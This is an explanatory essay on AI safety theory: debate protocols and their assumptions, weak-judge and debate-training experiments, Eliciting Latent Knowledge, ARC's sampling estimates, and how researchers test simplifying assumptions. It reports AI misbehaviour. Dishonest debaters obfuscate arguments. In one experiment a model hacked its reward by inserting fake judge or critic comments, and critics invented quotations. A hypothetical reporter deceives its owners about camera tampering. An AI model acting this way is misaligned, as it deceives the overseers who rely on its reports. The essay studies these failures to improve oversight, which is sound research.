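A dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw in its argument is. It can choose a subclaim that would probably be true if the conclusion were true, and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. It argues that this subclaim supports the conclusion, then defends the subclaim with further subclaims of the same kind.

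Suppose one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, but Bob, the debater challenging the argument, can say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the false one. A judge who checks steps at random must check 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the argument is sound, a dishonest Bob can make the same complaint, and the judge will see almost the same thing. In one of the honest physics arguments, the debaters' probabilities for the final subclaims differed by at most about four percentage points.

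Some long arguments are easier to check. If an argument has 1,000 steps and its conclusion can be false only when at least 100 of them are false, then checking about 29 steps at random gives a 95% chance of finding a flaw whenever the conclusion is false.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own resources. The guarantee falls from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may use randomness. The assumption of unlimited debaters therefore hid most of the difficulty. An expert may also be justifiably confident from experience without having an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

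### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debater to polynomial time but lets the dishonest debater compute without limit. In one version, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks that step. In the small prime-counting example, Alice would list all 16 numbers, mark each as prime or not, and keep a running total. Bob would read the list and point to 15.

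Bob can always find the flaw because every step is written down and he can check each one. For an argument of T steps, he needs on the order of T log T operations, and the number of human judgements doesn't depend on T. Since the guarantee holds against an unlimited liar, it also holds against any weaker one.

The new assumption is that somebody can write out an argument in steps that a person could check. This isn't conservative, because the guarantee doesn't cover questions without such an argument. Nobody could write out a list of 2^1000 numbers, and even an argument of polynomial length may be too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that it may be infeasible for an AI system to produce an argument a human can judge, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

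A second assumption is that the debaters can predict human judgement accurately at every step. Suppose Bob misjudges one step in 10,000, and Alice's argument has a million steps with one real flaw. He will see about 100 false flaws as well as the real one. If he can't tell them apart, he faces the same problem as with an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debaters with only approximate knowledge of human judgement would be good enough.

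People also disagree with each other, so the paper has a version for random judgements. Alice states how likely a person is to accept each step, and if Bob objects to one of her probabilities, the judge polls people about that step. This version requires an amplification factor K, which limits how far errors in these probabilities can shift the probability of the final conclusion. An argument with 1,000 steps that must all be right can have K = 1,000. If people accept each step with probability 99.9% instead of 100%, the chance that they accept all of them falls to 37%.

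The number of human judgements grows as K², so the method saves effort only if K is well below √T, which is 1,000 for a million-step argument. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million judgements to settle one objection, because the poll has to measure agreement to within 1/600. A less cautious design would presumably need far fewer.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies similar protocols with only one AI system, which would remove the need for a competing debater.

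### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to debates that explore only part of a long argument. They no longer require Bob to locate the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the next topic.
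4. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and the gain is proportional to its size.

In earlier rounds, Alice can also gain by spotting inconsistencies between Bob's probability for a claim and his probabilities for its subclaims.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, and both debaters know that one is false but not which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. It is also 0 if she says that 90% is too high, so obfuscation doesn't help her.

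Now suppose all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it. A dishonest Bob can still say that one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. He has completely rejected a true conclusion, but Alice gains only 0.1 by challenging any one subclaim, and would gain only 0.001 if there were 1,000 subclaims.

The theorem therefore assumes stability in order to guarantee that an honest Alice wins. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. If ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies support a drug. If 200 of 300 studies do, overturning the majority means rejecting 50 of the 200, or a quarter. Bob would have to introduce an average error of 25% across the 200, so ρ is 1/0.25 = 4, and it stays at 4 for any number of studies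 if two-thirds support the drug.

Stability also determines how quickly training could work. Suppose each claim has ten subclaims and there are six levels, which gives a million final subclaims. If one is false and Bob searches at random, he finds it about once in a million debates. With ρ = 2, the new protocol should give a useful training signal after about 2⁶ = 64 debates, ignoring constants.

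The guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't use stability. If stability fails, a dishonest Alice still can't gain on average, but an honest one may lose. Assuming stability is therefore harmless for the claim that debate doesn't reward false answers, but it isn't conservative for the claim that debate rewards true ones. Scientific evidence often has the redundancy that stability requires, whereas one bad step can invalidate a mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit computer-checkable proofs of mathematical subclaims and use the new protocol for the rest.

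The guarantee for true answers also requires that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim she might raise, and the guarantee against false answers requires a good enough Bob. The theorem shows that a suitable strategy for Bob exists and bounds its size relative to Alice's. But the proof constructs that strategy from the true answers, so nobody could run the construction, and training would have to find the strategy some other way.

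The bound on Bob's work is also large. With q subclaims per claim and d levels, it grows roughly as 2^(3q) × ρ^(2d) if Bob must be accurate enough to make honesty the better strategy. The full argument has about q^d steps, so for deep arguments the bound is smaller than this only if ρ² is less than q. With ρ = 4, that requires at least 17 subclaims per claim, which makes the factor 2^(3q) more than 10^15. A real estimator may need much less work, but the theorem doesn't show this.

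An early version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this by limiting the error in each subclaim's overall probability.

### Learning what the judge will accept

The theorems so far describe good strategies for debaters who already know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its debaters know only that the judge belongs to a given set, and after each debate they see the verdict but not the true answer.

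Competition makes a liar easier to catch if the debaters know the judge, but it can prevent learning if they don't. In some cases, two opposed debaters can never learn to give the right answers, although two cooperating debaters could learn after a fixed number of mistakes. An opponent who is trying to win may choose arguments that reveal little about the judge.

Wrong verdicts from the judge can also multiply a learner's mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct problems where a learner with a perfect judge can succeed with d mistakes, but k wrong verdicts force any learner to make on the order of dk mistakes. With d = 10 and k = 100, that is about 1,000, ignoring constants. In ordinary online learning with a Littlestone dimension of 10, a learner who sees 100 wrong labels makes only about 140 mistakes. These are worst cases, but they show that a low error rate in the judge doesn't guarantee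 a low error rate in the trained system.

### Experiments with weak judges

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer without an opponent. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 experiment on factual disputes, found that debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy for all five kinds of judge it compared. The largest difference was 19 percentage points.

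Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of language models on programming and logic problems. A stronger model proposed a solution, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The score averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones:

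| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points. In all five pairs, the debater was better than the judge at solving the problems. But debate helped only where the critic was also clearly better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

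This experiment tests a modest version of the assumption that the honest side can find the flaw. It also shows a large gap between practice and the PSPACE theorem, in which the judge's power comes from many rounds of argument. Here, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

### Training with debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model instead of only testing a judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, which didn't change during training, judged each solution either alone or after reading a critique. The same model acted as solver and critic, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

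| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. Its effect later in training may matter more. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which is useful because trainers without correct answers can't tell when to stop.

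The result depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. A 150-word limit prevented this, but it also restricts how well a critic can explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge. They also report that a separate 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues found both higher accuracy and more exploitation of the judge.

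A second round of argument helped when the judge was very weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Letting the solver reply to the critic then brought accuracy almost back to the level the normal judge reached with one critique. The extra round did not make the debaters honest, however. The critic often invented quotations, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations.

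In a further test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the correct answers. It learned to recognize wrong solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth, so a debater that can find the flaw in a solution may still lose.

### Human judges

People and language models may make different mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false general belief about the topic.

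Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant difference. Even after a debate, people were wrong more than 40% of the time on questions where guessing would be wrong half the time. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant. An experiment with one kind of judge is therefore weak evidence about another kind.

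These experiments mainly test whether the judge is reliable, which the complexity theorems largely assume. They provide little evidence about obfuscation or stability. In Carro and colleagues' debates, each side made three statements of at most 100 words, and in the other two 2026 experiments the judge could read the whole solution. The opposing debaters were also copies of the same model, so none of the experiments tested an honest debater against a much stronger liar. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates are still the closest test of what happens when an argument is too long for either side to find the flaw.

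## How alignment researchers choose and test their simplifications

The first theorem about debate assumed that both debaters had unlimited computation, and its main weakness became clear only when people with limited time and knowledge tried to debate. Alignment researchers disagree about whether such idealizations are a good place to start.

### Starting with unlimited computing power

In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine then on show in the United States. He correctly argued that a person was inside it. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but that no chess move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent may do anything.

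Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess shows that a machine doesn't need to know what its opponent will do, because it can consider every legal reply. Poe had missed this. In principle, the machine could list all possible continuations to the end of the game, mark each as a win, draw or loss, and work backwards, assuming that both players choose their best moves. The list is finite, because the game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. But with 30 legal moves per turn and games of 80 turns, it would contain about 10^118 continuations. Shannon therefore turned to practical shortcuts, such as looking a few moves ahead and counting pieces. In 1997, Deep Blue became the first computer to beat the world champion in a match.

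Unbounded analysis means working out how to solve a problem on a computer with unlimited power, as Shannon first did for chess. Its supporters argue that anyone who can't write such a program doesn't yet understand the problem. They think this is true of alignment, because nobody knows how to program a well-behaved AI even with unlimited computing power. If so, the field's understanding of alignment is closer to Poe's understanding of chess machines, which he argued were impossible, than to Shannon's.

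The monotonicity argument partly supports them, since whatever is impossible with unlimited computation is also impossible with less. But failing to find a solution is much weaker evidence than an impossibility proof, and Poe believed he had a proof.

The argument also assumes that only the person solving the problem gets the extra computing power. As far as anyone knows, two strangers can agree on a secret key over a public line if eavesdroppers have limited computing power. This is impossible if eavesdroppers have unlimited power, so someone who insisted on an unbounded solution first would have given up on this kind of cryptography. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, notes that most cryptographic guarantees assume an attacker limited to polynomial time. It argues that alignment researchers should assume such a limit only if they have evidence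 for it or can enforce it, not just because it makes a proof possible.

### Two pitfalls of unbounded analysis

Supporters of unbounded analysis warn about two mistakes that are easy to make when nobody can run the program. One is to simplify away the confusing part of the problem. Suppose an agent wants to build a successor that shares its goals. With unlimited computation, the agent could simulate the successor exactly and check everything it would do before approving it. But an agent that contains a full simulation of its successor must be larger than the successor, so it could build only successors weaker than itself. This leaves out the original question of how an agent could trust a successor at least as capable as itself, whose individual actions it can't foresee.

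The researchers responded to the objection by requiring the agent to approve its successor through general reasoning, without knowing each of the successor's actions in advance. They then gave the agent unlimited time to search for logical proofs, and the problem was still hard. If both agents act only on what they can prove, the first has to prove that the successor's proofs are reliable. But a theorem by Martin Löb implies that a consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Agents that reason with probabilities might not face the same difficulty.

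The other mistake is to give the confusing part a symbol and leave it undefined. AIXI, an idealized agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, has a complete mathematical definition. It chooses actions to maximize a reward signal, and only its observations, rewards and actions cross the boundary between it and the world. A real robot has no such boundary and could drop an anvil on its own head. A theorist might allow for this by writing the value of an action as

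expected reward from its effects on the outside world + R,

where R is the value of its effects on the robot's own hardware. This looks like a solution, but R now contains the whole problem. A programmer would notice the gap on reaching the line that calculates R, even with an unlimited computer. Both mistakes tend to produce papers that are suspiciously easy to write.

### Searching for the worst case

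Paul Christiano prefers to look for training methods that work in every situation he can't rule out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this approach as a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker tries to describe a plausible case where it goes badly wrong. The builder must propose something else each time the breaker succeeds, and a method is ready for testing in practice when the breaker runs out of ideas.

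In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans protect the diamond, while others let a thief take it but leave the camera showing a convincing picture of it still in place. The predictor must in some sense represent this difference, or it couldn't forecast the picture. The owners therefore want to train a second part, the reporter, to say truthfully whether the diamond is still there.

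The builder first proposes training the reporter on simple situations where people know the right answer. The breaker then supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which variables depend on which and probabilities for each dependence. An honest reporter would translate the predictor's variables into the human ones. A dishonest reporter would instead say what a person watching the video would believe. Because people are right about all the training examples, the two reporters give the same answers in training and get the same score, and they differ only when a plan fools the camera.

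Next, the builder has one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and record what really happened. If the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws and an observer doesn't think of it, a reporter that imitates the observer now gets a bad score. But the breaker can imagine a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter gets a perfect score in training and still fails on plans no person could understand.

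Christiano and colleagues accept that no real network will be a tidy Bayes net. But they argue that such a network is logically consistent and physically possible, so a method meant for the worst case must work on it. They also fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning. Simple cases let them reject such methods quickly, without waiting for experiments.

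The Bayes-net assumption is conservative for refuting the claim that a method always works, because one failure is enough. It isn't conservative for arguing that a method that handles Bayes nets will also handle real networks. A failure on a Bayes net also doesn't show that a method will fail in practice. For example, the simplex method can take exponentially many steps on Klee and Minty's cube, but it works well on most real linear programs.

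### Whether a messier mind could be easier

In an online discussion of the vault problem, one reader questioned whether the Bayes net was the worst case. One of the researchers had said that a messier model of human reasoning offered no obvious way to make the problem easier. The reader suggested that, if so, the messier model might be harder.

The researchers replied that the Bayes net was only the breaker's first move. The builder can't dismiss it as unrealistic, but once the builder has dealt with it, the breaker can try something messier. They also allowed that messiness could help the builder. For example, people can learn by doing experiments, and a builder may use that ability even though a fixed Bayes net lacks it. They doubted that this would change the overall picture, but they had no proof.

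Messiness could also change the network size at which a method fails. Christiano and colleagues imagine a method that works for Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters but might work for a messy network with up to a trillion, because most of the network's parameters wouldn't belong to a single model. The numbers are a caricature, but a thousandfold difference would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to use the method.

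Some critics object that worst-case assumptions usually make a problem impossible to solve. In machine learning, for example, no method predicts well if any pattern may occur. Defenders reply that a more modest goal may still be achievable, such as doing nearly as well as the best rule in some set. For temperature thresholds, even that goal is impossible unless the adversary or the thermometer's precision is limited. Defenders hope, but have not shown, that preventing an AI from deliberately harming people is also achievable under worst-case assumptions.

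How seriously to take a far-fetched failure depends on why someone is considering it. If a capable AI is searching for flaws in its supervision, it may find one that random testing would almost never reveal. If training instead picks one of many possible systems without favouring bad ones, and half of them are safe, the chance of a safe result is about half. Researchers may also assume the worst because it is convenient. Cryptographers, for example, assume that someone is always listening, because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is.

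### Idealized agents and trained networks

Researchers also disagree about whether perfect reasoners are good models of trained systems at all. One argument in favour is that a competent agent needs an accurate picture of the world, and a perfect Bayesian whose hypotheses include the truth ends up with one too, so the two pictures must be similar. A design that is dangerous when a perfect Bayesian carries it out will therefore probably be dangerous in any agent competent enough to matter, and the danger is easier to spot in the ideal version.

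Critics reply that a trained network may not contain a separate goal, world model and planner, so no part of it has to approximate the ideal agent. The argument also infers similar behaviour from similar beliefs or performance, which doesn't always follow. In the earlier example with two actions, an agent could earn almost the best possible total and still take the losing action on every choice after the fiftieth.

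The argument is strongest for failures that result from accurate beliefs. If tampering with a camera earns a higher reward, a more accurate model is more likely to predict that. The argument is weaker for theorems that use exact optimality. The power-seeking theorem turned out not to need optimality, but Turner had to prove that separately.

### Averages instead of worst cases

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano now leads, states much of its recent theory in terms of averages. It wants to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with probability one in a million. The catastrophe then has probability 10^-18, so finding one by random testing would take around 10^18 trials. Someone who understood this structure could estimate the three probabilities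 separately, with about three million trials in total, and multiply them.

The Center's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has a short explanation that lets an estimator do at least as well as random sampling. Let M(c, x) be the network's output in context c on a random input x, and let G(c) be the estimate of its average output in that context. In the time that 1/ε² runs of the network would take, up to a constant factor, the estimator must achieve

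average over c of (G(c) − average over x of M(c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M(c, x) over x.

The right-hand side is the average squared error from sampling 1/ε² inputs. If ε = 0.01, the estimator has to match the accuracy of 10,000 samples.

Averaging over contexts prevents the "explanation" from simply stating the answer, as it could if there were only one question. Another version of the conjecture also averages over the random choices in training. It requires a second program to produce the explanation during training, in about the time that training takes.

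The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term the Center hasn't fully defined. Roughly, it must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has 20 yes/no inputs, a simple analysis suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 in all 100 trials. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would use 1 for the 100 tested inputs and 0 for the other million or so, which gives an average of about 0.0001. This is far too low if the network always outputs 1, but the Center expects that such a network would have a short explanation that would correct the estimate.

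Pessimism about a network makes sense if it might behave well only when tested. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* holds that researchers need to be pessimistic about the network but not about the world. Training has optimized the network's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimized nature that way. Researchers may therefore use sampling to learn about the world, but not about the network. The distinction is less clear for a public chatbot, because some of its users look for inputs that make it fail.

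Even the Center doesn't expect to analyse every possible finished network. Most cryptographers believe programs can be scrambled using a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and always give the same outputs, no efficient observer could tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Analysing a network whose weights were scrambled this way could be hopeless. The Center therefore plans to watch training and record each structure as it forms. A network that looks bizarre on its own may be a typical product of a known process, which would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one.

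*Heuristic explanations*, part of Shallow Review's survey of alignment research, lists the Center's target as the "worst case". But some versions of the conjecture average over contexts and training runs, so a method could satisfy them and still be badly wrong about one network.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proves an average-case result for wide networks with random weights. Its method estimates their average output more accurately than sampling does, without running them. But random weights contain no learned structure, so the method doesn't need an explanation of the network. The result therefore doesn't test whether anyone can find explanations for trained networks.

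In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds to a riskier bet, that finding the explanation is about as easy as finding the phenomenon. He puts the Alignment Research Center's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He still considers the work worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

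### Kinds of unrealistic assumption

Philosophers of science have studied similar disputes in economics, where Milton Friedman claimed that more significant theories have more unrealistic assumptions. Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had confused three kinds of assumption. A negligibility assumption states that some factor has too little effect to matter. A domain assumption states where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption only makes the theory easier to develop, and the theorist intends to drop it later.

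The assumption that debaters have unlimited computation could be any of these. As a negligibility assumption, it means trained debaters are strong enough that their limits don't matter. Obfuscated arguments are a reason to doubt this. As a domain assumption, it restricts the theorem to questions the debaters can fully solve. As a heuristic assumption, it makes the theorem a first step towards results about limited debaters, such as doubly-efficient debate.

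Musgrave suggests that criticism can change an assumption from the first kind to the second and then to the third without anyone noticing. Each change makes the assumption easier to defend and the theorem less informative about real systems. Someone who still cites the theorem as evidence that debate will work needs the assumption to be of the first kind, or needs evidence that real questions fall within the domain.

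### Checking a result with several false models

The biologist Richard Levins proposed in 1966 that modellers check a result by deriving it from several models with different simplifications. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" (quoted in Harris, 2021, *The epistemic value of independent lies*). Philosophers call this method robustness analysis.

Their favourite example is a model of predators and prey. Suppose the prey multiply at rate r, the predators die at rate m, and each captured prey adds b predators. If V is the number of prey, P the number of predators and C the rate of capture, then

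dV/dt = rV − C

dP/dt = bC − mP.

The usual model sets C = aVP. With r = 1, m = 0.5, b = 0.1 and a = 0.01, the populations balance at 500 prey and 100 predators. If a pesticide kills both species at an extra rate of 0.1, r falls to 0.9 and m rises to 0.6. The balance then moves to 600 prey and 90 predators, so poisoning both species increases the number of prey.

*Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) distinguishes three kinds of assumption. In a predator-prey model, substantial assumptions describe the mechanism of interest, which is that predators eat prey and depend on them. Galilean assumptions leave out other known causes, such as a limited food supply for the prey. Tractability assumptions, such as the formula C = aVP, only make the mathematics manageable. Kuorikoski and colleagues worry mainly about results that depend on tractability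 assumptions, because a result that disappears when the modeller changes an arbitrary formula may be an artefact. If a result disappears when the modeller adds a food limit, the modeller has learned that food matters.

The pesticide result still holds when the model limits food to what 2,000 prey can live on. With that limit, the pesticide moves the balance from 500 prey and 75 predators to 600 prey and 60 predators.

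Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, argue that robustness analysis helps researchers discover hypotheses but doesn't confirm them. Odenbaugh (2013), in *Robustness Redux*, describes a dilemma for modellers who replace one assumption with another. If the replacement is true, they can use it and don't need robustness analysis. If it is also false, they still have to worry about relying on a false assumption.

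Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, reply that no model is free of false assumptions, so confidence has to come in degrees. They agree that robustness doesn't help when the substantial assumptions are false. Harris criticizes the comparison between agreement among models and agreement among independent measurements. If several bathroom scales from different makers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person's weight caused the readings. But a fact about real animals doesn't cause equations to agree, so the agreement of several false models needs another explanation.

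Sometimes a general proof removes the need to rely on agreement among false models. When the populations balance, prey growth equals captures (rV = C) and predator births equal predator deaths (bC = mP), so V/P = m/(br). The pesticide therefore raises the ratio of prey to predators from 5 to about 6.7 for any hunting formula that allows a balance, although the absolute numbers depend on the formula. The proof replaces a false assumption with a weaker one that is plausibly true.

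The modeller's choice of what to vary also matters. Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?*, draws on an example from the philosopher James Woodward. Newton's theory predicts the wrong planetary orbits if someone changes the gravitational constant, but this is no objection to the theory, because the constant has one known value. A prediction that needs one particular value for how much people care about fairness is more suspect, because that value probably differs between people and situations.

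Christiano and colleagues report that similar counterexamples appear in every simple test case they have tried, which makes it less likely that the failures are artefacts of Bayes nets in particular. But this is a kind of robustness argument that can't show simplicity itself is harmless, because all the test cases are simple.

### Four practical tests

To check whether an assumption is conservative, a researcher can begin by writing down the exact conclusion and asking whether the realistic case adds or removes options for each party. In doubly-efficient debate, for example, real liars have fewer strategies than the unlimited liar in the theorem, so the assumption is conservative for the guarantee that the honest side can win. The test is inconclusive when the realistic case removes options from both sides, as it did in the original version of debate.

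Researchers can also check whether a solution relies on the simplifying assumption. If no step of a proof uses the assumption, the result holds without it. Gaussian elimination, by contrast, relies on noise-free data to learn a parity function. When a solution does rely on the assumption, another method may still solve the realistic problem, but researchers learn little about that problem from the existing solution.

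If the solution does use the assumption, researchers can make the assumption slightly false and measure how quickly the result gets worse. In Doyle's example, an error of just over 1% in the strength of the control caused instability. Researchers have to repeat the calculation for each system because no single margin of error is safe for all of them. A solution that tolerates small errors may still fail with large ones.

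The last question is whether the result still holds if an adversary controls whatever the researcher made an assumption about. For example, measurement error protects a learner of temperature thresholds, but not if an attacker can type in the numbers. This test is too strict when nothing is searching for weaknesses, as when the assumed stiffness of a steel spring is off by a fixed amount. It is appropriate for a trained network if training might have rewarded it for fooling its supervisors.

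Someone has to write an assumption down before any of the four tests can be applied to it. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* gives the example of side-channel attacks, which exploit details that proofs about a security system usually leave out, such as how much power the processor uses. Experiments can expose such omissions, as the physics debates did with obfuscated arguments.
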